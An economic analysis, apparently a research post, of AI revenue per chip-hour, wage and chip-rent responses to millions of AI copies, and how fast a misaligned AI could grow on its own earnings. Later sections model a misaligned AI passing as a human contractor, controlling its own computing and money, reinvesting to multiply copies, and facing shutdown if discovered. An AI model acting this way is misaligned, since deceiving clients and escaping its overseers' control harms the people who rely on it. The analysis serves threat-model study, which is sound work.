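### What AI companies actually earn

Epoch AI's median estimate was that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 7 million people in October 2025. At $50 an hour and 2,000 hours a year per person, that work would bring in $700 billion a year. OpenAI's run rate, which is its most recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was just over $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about 1/35 of that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026, which is still only a quarter of $700 billion.

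Revenue per chip-hour is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on how many workers a chip is worth. OpenAI earned about $1.34 per chip-hour, assuming $20 billion in revenue and 1.7 million H100-equivalents running all year. Epoch's 90% interval for the number of chips gives a range of $1.04 to $1.83. The 7 million imaginary workers, running on 480,000 chips, would earn $166 per chip-hour (own calculations).

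OpenAI's revenue may not even have covered the rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, and reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI's revenue for that year was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that relies on press reports of the accounts. (The revenue for the year is well below the run rate of $20 billion because OpenAI was growing so fast. An estimate of what a company earned in a year shouldn't use its run rate in December.)

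Both companies have grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had not risen for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

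Epoch AI's chip counts end in December 2025. For 2026, the table assumes that both companies' computing power grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch considered likely in May.

| | Run rate | H100-equivalents | Revenue per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 1.7 million | $1.34 |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 6.2 million (projected) | $0.92 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.2 million | $0.86 |
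| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 3.8 million (projected) | $2.45 |

(Last column and projections: own calculations.)

The projection for Anthropic roughly fits what it spent. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense at $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The same growth rate implies 2.8 million chips in the middle of that quarter, which works out to $1.58 per chip-hour, within Epoch's range for 2024. There is no such check for OpenAI, so the fall in its figure from $1.34 to $0.92 could mean that it added chips more slowly than expected.

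The two companies also count revenue differently. You and Bye explain that when a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than twofold per chip-hour. Epoch estimates that sales through cloud platforms were only 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models in 2025.

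Neither company made an operating profit in the third quarter. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1*. Sacra says Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs more than capacity booked in advance. A population of copies that grew quickly would have the same problem.

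### Why the chips earn so little

If all of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had run copies at Epoch's median rate, they would have done the work of 25 million people. At $100,000 per person, that is $2.5 trillion a year, or 127 times OpenAI's revenue run rate (own calculation).

Half of OpenAI's computing went to research and training instead of serving users, which accounts for a factor of two. The share is higher at Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which analyzes the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

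Free users take some of the rest. PYMNTS reports that only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. Paying users presumably use it more heavily than free users, so their share of the tokens is larger than 8.5%, but OpenAI hasn't said how large. Free users matter less at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that they cost the company at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, or about a fifth of what it spent on serving free and paying users combined.

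Customers also keep most of the value. An hour of work that would cost $50 from a person may cost a few dollars in tokens, and as long as several companies sell similar models, competition keeps the price closer to the cost of computing than to the wage. When computing costs fall, much of the saving goes to the customer. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, with no reduction in Anthropic's margins. In October, OpenAI released a model for invoices and data entry at half the price of two of its other models.

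Finally, much of what the models do doesn't replace paid work. A real job includes tasks that the models can't do, so the employer still needs the employee. Epoch's figure of 7 million workers doesn't account for those tasks. People also ask chatbots many questions that they would never have paid a person to answer.

No one has measured the last two effects separately. Suppose, for example, that free users use half of OpenAI's inference tokens and that customers pay $5 for work worth $50. Together with the factor of two for research and training, this gives 2 × 2 × 10 = 40. The remaining factor of about 3 would then come from work that replaces no paid hours, though other splits fit just as well.

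Anthropic's accounts separate the cost of serving paying customers from the cost of research and free users. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.29 billion, almost seven times the $2.38 billion it spent on serving paying customers. If a chip-hour costs about $2, each chip-hour used to serve them earned about $14 (own calculation). This is only a twelfth of $166, but about ten times the $1.34 that OpenAI earned per chip-hour across its whole fleet.

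In the same accounts, Anthropic spent 15 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving customers and 19 cents on partner fees and marketing, which left 66 cents. In the favourable case, a copy earns $45 per attempted hour, of which 11% goes to computing and 20% to fees, leaving 69%. The favourable case's proportions are therefore realistic for a company that sells its AI openly. But the accounts don't support the pay of $50 an hour, because Anthropic mostly sells tokens and subscriptions rather than finished work.

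A misaligned AI that passed for a human contractor might earn more, because it could charge by the job and keep the difference between the wage and the cost of computing, at least until clients noticed that a chatbot could do the same work for less. It also wouldn't have to use two thirds of its computing for research if it only wanted to earn money with the model it had.

Current AI revenue does not cap what human-level AI could earn, because current systems still fail at most whole projects. Anthropic's revenue per chip-hour almost tripled in ten months, if the projected chip count is right. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing, so a lack of buyers was not limiting its revenue. But these buyers came to a well-known company and paid far less than a human wage.

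### Changing one input at a time

Changing the inputs one by one, starting from the favourable case of $62,000 a year, shows which ones matter. The ranges come mostly from the earlier estimates, but the low value for buyers is a guess.

| Input changed | Unfavourable value | Income per copy | Favourable value | Income per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour (w) | $10 | $4,400 | $60 | $76,400 |
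| Running cost (c) | $40 | −$8,000 | $1 | $70,000 |
| Hours with a buyer (u) | 25% | $15,500 | 100% | $62,000 |
| Acceptance rate (p) | 50% | $30,000 | 95% | $66,000 |
| Share kept after fees (k) | 0.64 | $47,600 | 0.9 | $71,000 |

(All own calculations, for an operator who rents chips only when there is work.)

The favourable values raise profit only slightly, because the case is already optimistic. The unfavourable values for pay and running cost reduce profit the most, and only the one for running cost turns it into a loss. If the AI were not human-level, p would matter most. If p were 2.5%, the best rate on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the copy would lose $8,000 a year.

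How much an error in pay matters depends on how thin the margin is. If pay changes by 1%, net income changes by

**k × p × w ÷ (k × p × w − c)**

percent. In the favourable case, this is 36 ÷ 31, or about 1.2, so a 10% cut in pay costs the copy 12% of its net income. For the contractor it is 8 ÷ 4, or 2, and the same cut costs 20%. Close to break-even, the formula goes to infinity, and a small error in any input can change a large profit into a loss.

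The number of copies is by far the largest source of error in total income, though it doesn't affect income per copy. Epoch's 90% interval for the amount of work OpenAI's chips could do spans a factor of 750, while the range for pay spans a factor of six.

### Inputs that move together

Changing one input at a time ignores the connections between them. The most important one is between the number of copies and the running cost, because both depend on how much computing an hour of work takes. Let g be the number of chip-hours needed for one human-equivalent hour. Then

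**hours of work = chip-hours ÷ g**

**running cost = g × rent per chip-hour**

An estimate that takes a high number of copies from one source and a running cost from another can therefore contradict itself.

The favourable case shows how easily this happens. At Epoch's median rate, a hundred million copies working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of those in operation at the end of 2025. Each hour of work would take about 0.2 chip-hours, which cost only 41 cents at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. If the $5 per hour of work in the favourable case all went to rent, each hour would take 2.5 chip-hours, and the same copies would need 57 million H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as were in operation (own calculations). Epoch's median and the $5 can both be right only if most of the $5 pays for something other than chips, such as the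 profit a developer includes in its list price.

Other inputs are connected too. A seller who asks for less money finds more buyers and has more work accepted, so u and p tend to rise as w falls. Differences in skill tend to move all three in the same direction, because a more capable AI can expect better pay and more buyers and will have more of its work accepted. Finding buyers for all the copies also becomes harder as their number grows.

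### Combining the errors

Income before computing costs is a product, N × H × u × k × p × w, and errors in a product are easiest to combine on a logarithmic scale. Each range becomes a factor f, by which the input could be too high or too low. For a range from $10 to $60, the middle on this scale is about $24, and f is √6, or about 2.4. If the inputs are independent, the factor for the whole product is

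**F = 10^√(Σ (log₁₀ f)²)**

Because of the squaring, one wide range can outweigh all the others. The calculation below covers human-level copies running on the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for inference in October 2025. It treats every range as a 90% interval, although only the first was published as one.

| Input | Range | Factor either way (f) | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
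| Work the chips can do | 0.4–300 million workers | 27 | 89% |
| Pay per hour (w) | $10–60 | 2.4 | 6% |
| Hours with a buyer (u) | 25–100% | 2.0 | 4% |
| Acceptance rate (p) | 50–95% | 1.4 | 1% |
| Share kept after fees (k) | 0.64–0.9 | 1.2 | under 1% |
| All together | | 34 | |

(All own calculations. The share is each input's part of the sum of squares.)

The middle estimate is $205 billion a year after fees, and the 90% range runs from $6 billion to $7 trillion. Including the uncertainty about the number of chips would leave F at 34, because Epoch's interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is only a factor of 1.3 either way.

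Computing costs have to be subtracted afterwards because profit can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $8.4 billion a year whether or not they are in use. Income after fees is below that in about 7% of cases, so the copies would probably make a profit, possibly a very large one.

This result depends on human-level work taking about as much computing per hour as current models' work. The next table repeats the calculation for a human-level AI that needs more computing.

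| Computing per hour of work | Middle estimate, after fees | 90% range | Chance that the copies lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Epoch's interval | $205 billion | $6 billion–$7 trillion | 7% |
| 10 times as much | $20 billion | $600 million–$690 billion | 34% |
| 100 times as much | $2 billion | $60 million–$69 billion | 75% |

(All own calculations. The chance of a loss assumes a bill of $8.4 billion for the chips.)

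The percentages are only as reliable as the ranges, and the method is crude in some ways. For example, it allows a few values of u and p above 100%, and its highest incomes are so large that wages could not stay fixed. But the order of the inputs is unlikely to change. If skill determined pay, acceptance and buyers, so that all three were high or low together, F would rise from 34 to 46, a modest change compared with the factor of 27 from a single input.

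Better measurements of how much computing an hour of work takes would therefore improve the estimate most. If we trusted the range of tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks and knew exactly how many tokens the chips could write, we would estimate that the chips could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. F would fall from 34 to about 5, and pay would account for 29% of the remaining uncertainty and buyers for 18%.

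### Four common mistakes

Some errors do not come from uncertain inputs. The table shows how four of them change the estimated yearly income of one copy (own calculations).

| Mistake | Correct income | Income with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Counting speed twice | $62,000 | $1.24 million |
| Using gross income as net | $62,000 | $90,000 |
| Using a benchmark score as the acceptance rate | −$2,900 | $18,600 |
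| Assuming a buyer for every hour | $15,500 | $62,000 |

Multiplying a worker count derived from tokens by the AI's thinking speed counts speed twice. A faster copy writes more tokens, so the worker count already includes its speed. The figure in the table is for a copy that supposedly works twenty times as fast as a person.

Gross income is too high by 45% in the favourable case, but for the contractor it is two and a half times net income.

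The benchmark row uses the contractor's pay and a running cost of $4. The copy would earn a modest profit if GPT-5.4's 83% on GDPval were an acceptance rate, but it would lose money at Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index.

The last row assumes that clients buy a quarter of the copy's hours and that the operator stops renting chips when there is no work. If the operator has to pay for chips for all 2,000 hours, the copy earns only $8,000.

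All four mistakes make the estimate too high, and their effects multiply. If buyers take only a quarter of its hours, a copy earns $15,500 a year, but someone who counts speed twice, forgets the costs and assumes a buyer for every hour would estimate $1.8 million.

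## How wages and chip prices respond to millions of copies

Large numbers of copies would compete with people and with one another for work, which would lower pay. They would also compete for chips, which would make the copies more expensive to run. How soon these effects matter depends on how much remote work there is.

### The size of the market

Freelance sites are the easiest market for an unknown contractor to reach, but also the smallest. Clients spent about $4 billion on Upwork in 2024 and roughly $1 billion on Fiverr. An AI copy that works 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour, with half its work accepted, earns $20,000 before fees and computing costs. At that rate, 250,000 copies would take all of the roughly $5 billion that clients spend on the two sites, which would require displacing every human freelancer there.

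The standard estimate of how much work people could do remotely is *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They used surveys of what workers in each occupation do, and ruled out occupations that involve tasks such as working outdoors or operating vehicles. The remaining 37% of American jobs paid 46% of wages. American wages and salaries totaled roughly $12 trillion in 2024, so the same share would be about $5.5 trillion, or 59 million jobs at an average of $47 an hour (own calculation). The market for copies is probably smaller, because Dingel and Neiman include jobs such as most teaching, and pupils may not learn much from a screen. In later surveys by Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, Americans worked from home on a little over a quarter of paid days.

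Worldwide estimates are rougher. In 2020 the International Labour Organization estimated that about one worker in six, or around 600 million people, could work from home. Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses a round figure of 1 billion knowledge workers. A billion people working 2,000 hours at $10 an hour would earn $20 trillion, about a third of what all the world's workers earn.

The last column of the table shows how much AI work it takes to lower pay by 10% if clients' total spending stays the same.

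| Market | Pay per year | Full-time jobs | AI work that lowers pay by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork and Fiverr | $5 billion | 125,000 | 14,000 jobs |
| US jobs that people can do at home | $5.5 trillion | 59 million | 6.6 million jobs |
| Knowledge work worldwide | $20 trillion | 1 billion | 111 million jobs |

(Own calculations.)

Milkweed concluded that the world's chips at the end of 2024 could add only about 1% to the knowledge workforce, because 4 million H100s could do the work of 8 million people. That figure needs two corrections, which roughly cancel out. The chips run around the clock, so they would replace 35 million full-time employees. But Milkweed priced an H100 at about $12 an hour, several times the usual rent, so it underestimated how much chip time an hour of work takes. At $2 an hour, the chips would replace only 6 million employees, or 0.6% of the knowledge workforce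 (own calculations).

The stock of chips has grown since then, and Epoch's more recent estimate of the computing needed per worker is lower. At the estimate's median rate, all the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have done the work of 340 million full-time employees (own calculation). None of the markets in the table could absorb that much work without pay falling.

### A simple model of demand

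A one-line model shows how pay responds:

**w = w0 × (1 + N/L)^(−1/e)**

Here w0 is hourly pay before the copies arrive, and L is the number of human workers, who keep working whatever the pay. N is the copies' accepted work, measured in full-time jobs. A copy that runs nonstop at human speed and has half its work accepted counts as 2.2 jobs. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage increase in the work clients buy when its price falls by 1%.

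If e is 1, clients always spend the same total, L × w0, however cheap the work gets, so human workers lose as much as the copies earn. When the copies do as much work as people, pay halves and the copies receive half the total. With more copies, their combined pay approaches the original wage bill but never exceeds it.

If e is 0.5, clients buy only a little more as work gets cheaper, so their total spending shrinks. The copies' combined pay is

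L × w0 × (N/L) ÷ (1 + N/L)²

which peaks at N = L, at a quarter of the original wage bill. Beyond that point, each additional copy reduces what all the copies earn together.

If e is above 1, clients spend more in total as work gets cheaper, and the copies' combined pay keeps growing. The table shows that pay as a share of the original wage bill.

| N/L | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
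| 0.1 | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 8% | 91% | 302% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 995% |

(Own calculations.)

A share of 302% of a $20 trillion market is about $60 trillion, more than half of the world's current output. The copies could earn that much only in a much larger economy.

The model greatly changes the figures at the top of the fixed-price income table but barely changes those at the bottom. The next table uses the favourable case, in which pay starts at $50 an hour. It assumes that the copies sell their work in the American market of 59 million jobs, where average pay is close to $50 an hour.

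| Copies | Fixed pay | e = 2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $62 billion | $61 billion | $61 billion | $60 billion |
| 10 million | $620 billion | $571 billion | $525 billion | $442 billion |
| 100 million | $6.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $129 billion |

(Net income per year, own calculations.)

With e at 0.5, someone who controlled all hundred million copies would earn more by running only about 34 million. These would earn $720 billion, more than five times as much as all hundred million would. Competing owners couldn't limit the number of copies this way, because each would gain by adding copies while the others didn't. They would keep adding them until pay fell to c ÷ (k × p), where a copy just covers its costs. That is about $7 an hour in the favourable case and $10 for the contractor, whose pay starts at $20.

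### How much more work would clients buy?

Economists have measured e mostly for modest changes in pay. In 2015, Andreas Lichter, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch combined 151 studies of employers, and their preferred long-run estimate is about 0.25. That estimate holds output fixed, so it leaves out the extra sales a firm makes when cheaper labour lets it cut its prices.

Studies of immigration capture more of this effect. In 2003 George Borjas found that when immigration increases the number of workers with a given education and experience by 10%, their pay falls by 3–4%, which implies an e of about 3 (own calculation). David Card found that wages in Miami hardly changed after Cuban refugees increased the city's labour force by 7% in 1980, although Borjas later disputed this for the least educated workers.

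Copies could double the supply of remote work or increase it tenfold, so an elasticity measured on a 10% change may not apply. The economist James Bessen gives the example of cotton weaving. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because demand was elastic and people bought much more cloth as it got cheaper. Eventually people had enough cloth and demand became inelastic, so further price cuts sold little more and employment fell.

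A common objection to all such models is that cheap labour creates new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles didn't exist in 1940. If a lawyer's time cost $1 an hour, a corner shop could have every contract checked. The copies could do much of the new work themselves, so for their income the objection is equivalent to assuming a high e. That assumption is probably right over decades, but in the first year or two most firms would still be organised around expensive labour, so an e between 0.5 and 1 seems safer.

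Pay could also fall sooner in individual occupations. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, so a million copies that all wrote software would cut developers' pay by about a third at e = 1 (own calculation). But copies can change occupation immediately, and their owners would move them as soon as other work paid more.

### How scarce chips take the profit

An operator will pay for a chip-hour up to the amount that copies can earn with it. If one human-equivalent hour takes g chip-hours, the highest rent that copies can pay is

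**k × p × w ÷ g**

In the favourable case, k × p × w is $36. At Epoch's median rate, g is about 0.2, so running cost would equal pay after fees at a rent of roughly $175 per chip-hour. An H100 rents for a few dollars an hour. If many buyers could turn a chip-hour into skilled labour, they would outbid one another until rents rose most of the way to that limit. At the limit, anyone renting chips would make no profit, and all the profit would go to the chips' owners.

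The limit falls as additional copies reduce what each copy earns. The table assumes that all 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 run copies for the American remote-work market.

| Computing per hour of work | Fixed pay | e = 2 | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Epoch's median | $175 | $70 | $28 | $4.60 |
| 10 times as much | $17.50 | $14 | $12 | $7.60 |
| 100 times as much | $1.75 | $1.70 | $1.70 | $1.60 |

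(Highest rent per chip-hour, own calculations.)

If human-level work takes 100 times the computing, the copies can't outbid the people who already rent the chips, so they wouldn't raise rents. If it takes no more computing than Epoch's median, rents could rise tenfold at e = 1, but much less at e = 0.5. In the last column, an AI that needs less computing can even pay a lower rent, because the additional work it does lowers pay by more than it saves on chips.

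### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo worked out where wages end up when computers can do all work. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), he writes the amount done of each kind of work, X, as

X = L + Q ÷ α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour, much like g above. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the total supply of computing grows without limit.

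He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, unless the price of that work rises without limit. It can keep growing without more supplementary work, and his examples of this include the arts, hospitality and customer support. In the long run, computers do all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

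Restrepo argues that computers would be used even in essential jobs where people have a comparative advantage. With only people doing those jobs, their output would stay fixed while the computers' output elsewhere kept growing. If both kinds of work are bottlenecks, the fixed output would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth using computers for that work too.

Once computers do all bottleneck work, a person who does an hour of it saves the computing that would have replaced that hour. Pay converges to the value of this saving:

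**wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the worker**

People who do only supplementary work earn less than this, since otherwise computers would do their work too. The right-hand side is also the cost of running a copy, so a copy earns just enough to cover its computing, as it does when operators bid rents up to the limit.

Wages don't fall to zero, because the computing that replaces a worker always has another use. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before. But wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing with its computing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing.

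Restrepo's figures suggest that this end point is years away. He estimates the computing power of the world's computers at 10^21 FLOP/s and that of a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the bottom of that range, 8 billion brains have 8,000 times the computing power of all the computers. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the computers would catch up in 7.5 years at the bottom of the range and 13 at the top (own calculations). They would catch up much sooner if an hour of work takes as little computing as Epoch's median implies.

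A larger problem with applying Restrepo's model here is that its computers can also do physical work by controlling machines, while a human-level AI works only from a computer. If AI made remote work abundant while building, nursing and farming still needed people, those jobs would be the bottleneck. Their pay would rise, and additional remote work would be worth less and less. The price of computing can stay high in Restrepo's model, but not in the demand model with a low e, because in his economy everything that makes remote work useful grows along with it.

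### Could computing become ten times dearer?

Dwarkesh Patel, in *why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), argues that chip rents could rise sharply within a few years. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while the leading developers' computing power grew threefold. If both trends continue, each developer has to earn more per chip. It can use a larger share of its chips to serve customers or take a larger margin, but neither the share nor the margin can keep rising for long. Patel therefore expects much of the increase in revenue per chip to come from higher computing prices.

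His central example is an AI software engineer that runs on a single H100 and is as good as a human one. At market pay for engineers, that H100 should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the rental price when he wrote. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that a chip running all year produces only as much as one full-time engineer.

Dwarkesh thinks chip supply can't respond quickly to demand. He splits the threefold yearly growth in AI computing power into a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from AI taking over production capacity that used to make chips for other devices. That last source of growth will run out once AI uses nearly all of the most advanced capacity, which he expects around the end of 2027. New factories depend on lithography machines that only one company makes.

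Dwarkesh doubts that 10 million additional engineers would lower engineers' pay. Economists generally believe that skilled immigration doesn't reduce wages in the long run, although he allows that this shock might be too big and too fast for the rule to hold. In the demand model, adding 10 million software engineers to the world's roughly 30 million would lower their pay by 25% at e = 1 and by 44% at e = 0.5. The chip would still be worth 11 times its rent in the first case and 8 times in the second. At e = 0.5, it would take nearly 90 million additional engineers to bring the chip's value down to its rent (own calculations).

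One reader of Dwarkesh's essay objected that the $250,000 is what the chip's work is worth, and that competition between AI companies would push the price of that work far lower. This seems right about what the companies can charge. But they also compete for chips, which pushes chip rents up, and the reader concedes that a chip shortage could keep rents high until supply expands.

Another objection is that immigrants spend their wages, which creates demand for other people's work. Dwarkesh's analogy between immigrants and copies is weak here because the copies' owners would have to do that spending, and they might spend much of the money on chips.

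Several readers pointed to smaller and more efficient models, which do the same work with fewer chips. These models make each task cheaper but also let each chip earn more, so whether rents fall depends on how much more work clients want. Another commenter noted that a better AI chemist still has to wait for trials on patients, and suggested that the $250,000 might fall to $50,000 once AI is widespread. At that figure, the chip would be worth about three times its rent rather than fifteen.

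Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a pioneer of such forecasts, expects a slower rise. In Dwarkesh's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), he said that computing costs $10–15 million a year per megawatt and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from it. He still expected most computing to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. Data centre companies usually need a signed customer before they can borrow to build, so most prices are fixed long before the chips run.

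Companies that build computing capacity before selling it can charge far more. According to Dwarkesh, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 per chip-hour (own calculation), roughly twice the market price at the time.

### What chip rents did in 2026

Rents for AI chips rose in 2026, but by far less than tenfold. In May, Epoch AI estimated that they had risen about 30% since the start of the year, probably because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) used for AI, which is the most comparable long series. The price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and chips for immediate rental had sold out.

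In another May analysis, Epoch AI estimated that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could supply 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second. Starting from the middle of both ranges, demand would exceed those chips' capacity in a little over a year (own calculation). Epoch called a shortage likely if the trends continued, but warned that its measures of demand were imperfect. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and smaller models would need fewer chips.

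By the autumn, prices had gone up further. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported. Later that month the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published price data from Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents. Two accounts of these data disagree:

| Chip | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, iXBT |
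|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |

The figures come from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and from *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT. Asianet Newsable gives 9% to 143% as the gap between actual rents and what steady depreciation would predict. The iXBT figures span the same range, so the site may have reported that gap as the rise itself.

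Chip rents fell in November. The US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Asian data centres began offering their spare capacity to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 rose from $4.55 a year earlier to $7.72 at the end of October, then fell to $7.19 in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises that report, quotes an executive who saw some multi-year rents drop by 30–40% within weeks, but adds that public prices cover only a small part of the market.

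Chip rents rose as AI revenue surged, which fits the idea that rents follow what buyers can earn with a chip. These movements also show that a change in export rules can affect rents as much over a few weeks. Even a moderate rise can sharply reduce the income of a seller with thin margins. If the contractor copy's $4 hourly running cost is all rent, a 30% increase cuts its net income from $4 an hour to $2.80, and a doubling reduces it to zero (own calculations).

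### Arriving early or late

Rival AI labour lowers pay in the same way as a misaligned AI's own copies do, because N in the demand model is the total number of copies, including rivals. A misaligned AI with only a thousand copies would still face low pay if companies were already selling the work of a hundred million.

The table compares two contractor copies, one that arrives when AI does 1% as much remote work as people and one that arrives when AI does as much as people. It assumes e = 1 and starting pay of $20. By the time the later copy arrives, an hour of work takes a fifth as much computing.

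| | Pay per hour | Running cost | Net income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, $4 of computing per hour | $19.80 | $4 | $3.92 |
| Early, ten times the computing | $19.80 | $40 | −$32.08 |
| Late, rents unchanged | $10 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Late, rents up fivefold | $10 | $4 | $0 |

(Own calculations, with 80% of pay kept after fees and half the work accepted.)

AI copies that arrive early find high pay and few competitors, but a new ability tends to be expensive to run, and when it is, the high pay doesn't help. Copies that arrive later are cheaper to run and have many more chips to rent. By then, clients can already buy the same work openly from a company they know, so the copies would probably have to charge less than the $10 in the table.

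If chip rents have also risen, an AI that arrives late makes no profit on rented chips. An AI that controlled its own chips would still earn their rental value, whether it ran copies on them or leased them out.

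## How fast a misaligned AI could grow on its own earnings

AI copies that a developer runs earn money for the developer, even if the copies are misaligned, so the income equation describes how fast the developer can grow. It describes an AI's growth only if the AI controls both the chips it runs on and the money it earns.

| | Copies run by their developer | AI that controls its own computing and earnings |
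|---|---|---|
| Pay | What a known company can charge | Contractor's pay, or less |
| Fees | Marketing and partners | Commissions, and probably a human helper |
| Chips | Owned, or leased for years | Rented at short notice |
| Who decides what to buy | Managers and shareholders | The AI, or a person acting for it |
| Effect of discovery | None, since clients know what they are buying | People may close its accounts and shut it down |

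Copies run by a developer can become numerous without earning anything for themselves. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* treats this as the default scenario, with the copies mostly behaving well while their numbers grow. Their growth depends on how fast the company adds chips, and OpenAI's supply has grown about fourfold a year. The calculations below are for an AI that has to fund its own growth.

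### What reinvestment does to $10,000

Suppose the AI spends all its money on computing, sells the work, waits for the pay and then spends everything again. A dollar buys 1/c hours of attempted work, and each hour brings in k × p × w after fees. The return on each dollar is therefore

**R = k × p × w ÷ c**

and a starting sum M grows to M × Rⁿ after n rounds.

In the favourable case from the income estimates, a copy earns $36 an hour after fees and costs $5 an hour to run, so R is 7.2. For illustration, the table starts with $10,000 and assumes a month between paying for the chips and receiving the earnings.

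| Rounds completed | Money available | Full-time copies it can run for a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 12 |
| 1 | $72,000 | 86 |
| 2 | $518,000 | 622 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 4,500 |
| 4 | $27 million | 32,000 |

(Own calculations, at 167 hours a month per copy.)

Because the return, R, is raised to a power, small differences in the inputs make a very large difference to the result. In the contractor case, the AI earns $8 an hour after fees and has a running cost of $4, so R is 2. With the 15% acceptance rate of current systems, R is 0.6, and the AI loses its money. An R of 1.05 describes a market where pay has fallen or rents have risen until copies barely cover their costs. In the long run in Restrepo's model, pay equals the cost of the computing that replaces a worker, so R falls to 1.

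| Return per dollar (R) | After 4 months | After 12 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (favourable) | $27 million | $194 trillion | 11 days |
| 2 (contractor) | $160,000 | $41 million | 1 month |
| 1.05 (thin margin) | $12,200 | $18,000 | 14 months |
| 0.6 (2026 acceptance rate) | $1,300 | $22 | none |

(Own calculations.)

The $194 trillion is more than the world produces in a year, so a return of 7.2 can't last that long. Errors in R also compound, so if an estimate of R is twice the true value, the sum after four rounds is 16 times too high.

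The payment delay matters as much as the return. If three months pass between paying for the chips and receiving the money, every doubling takes three times as long, and the $27 million arrives after a year. The delay includes the work itself, the client's review and any period when a marketplace holds the payment.

Ten thousand dollars may also be too little to start with. An AI that runs its own parameters needs enough chips to hold them, even to run one copy. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 needs at least two GB300 chips, which cost about $8,800 a month at $6 per chip per hour. A model ten times as large needs 18 chips, which cost about $79,000 a month (own calculations).

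### Clients run out before money does

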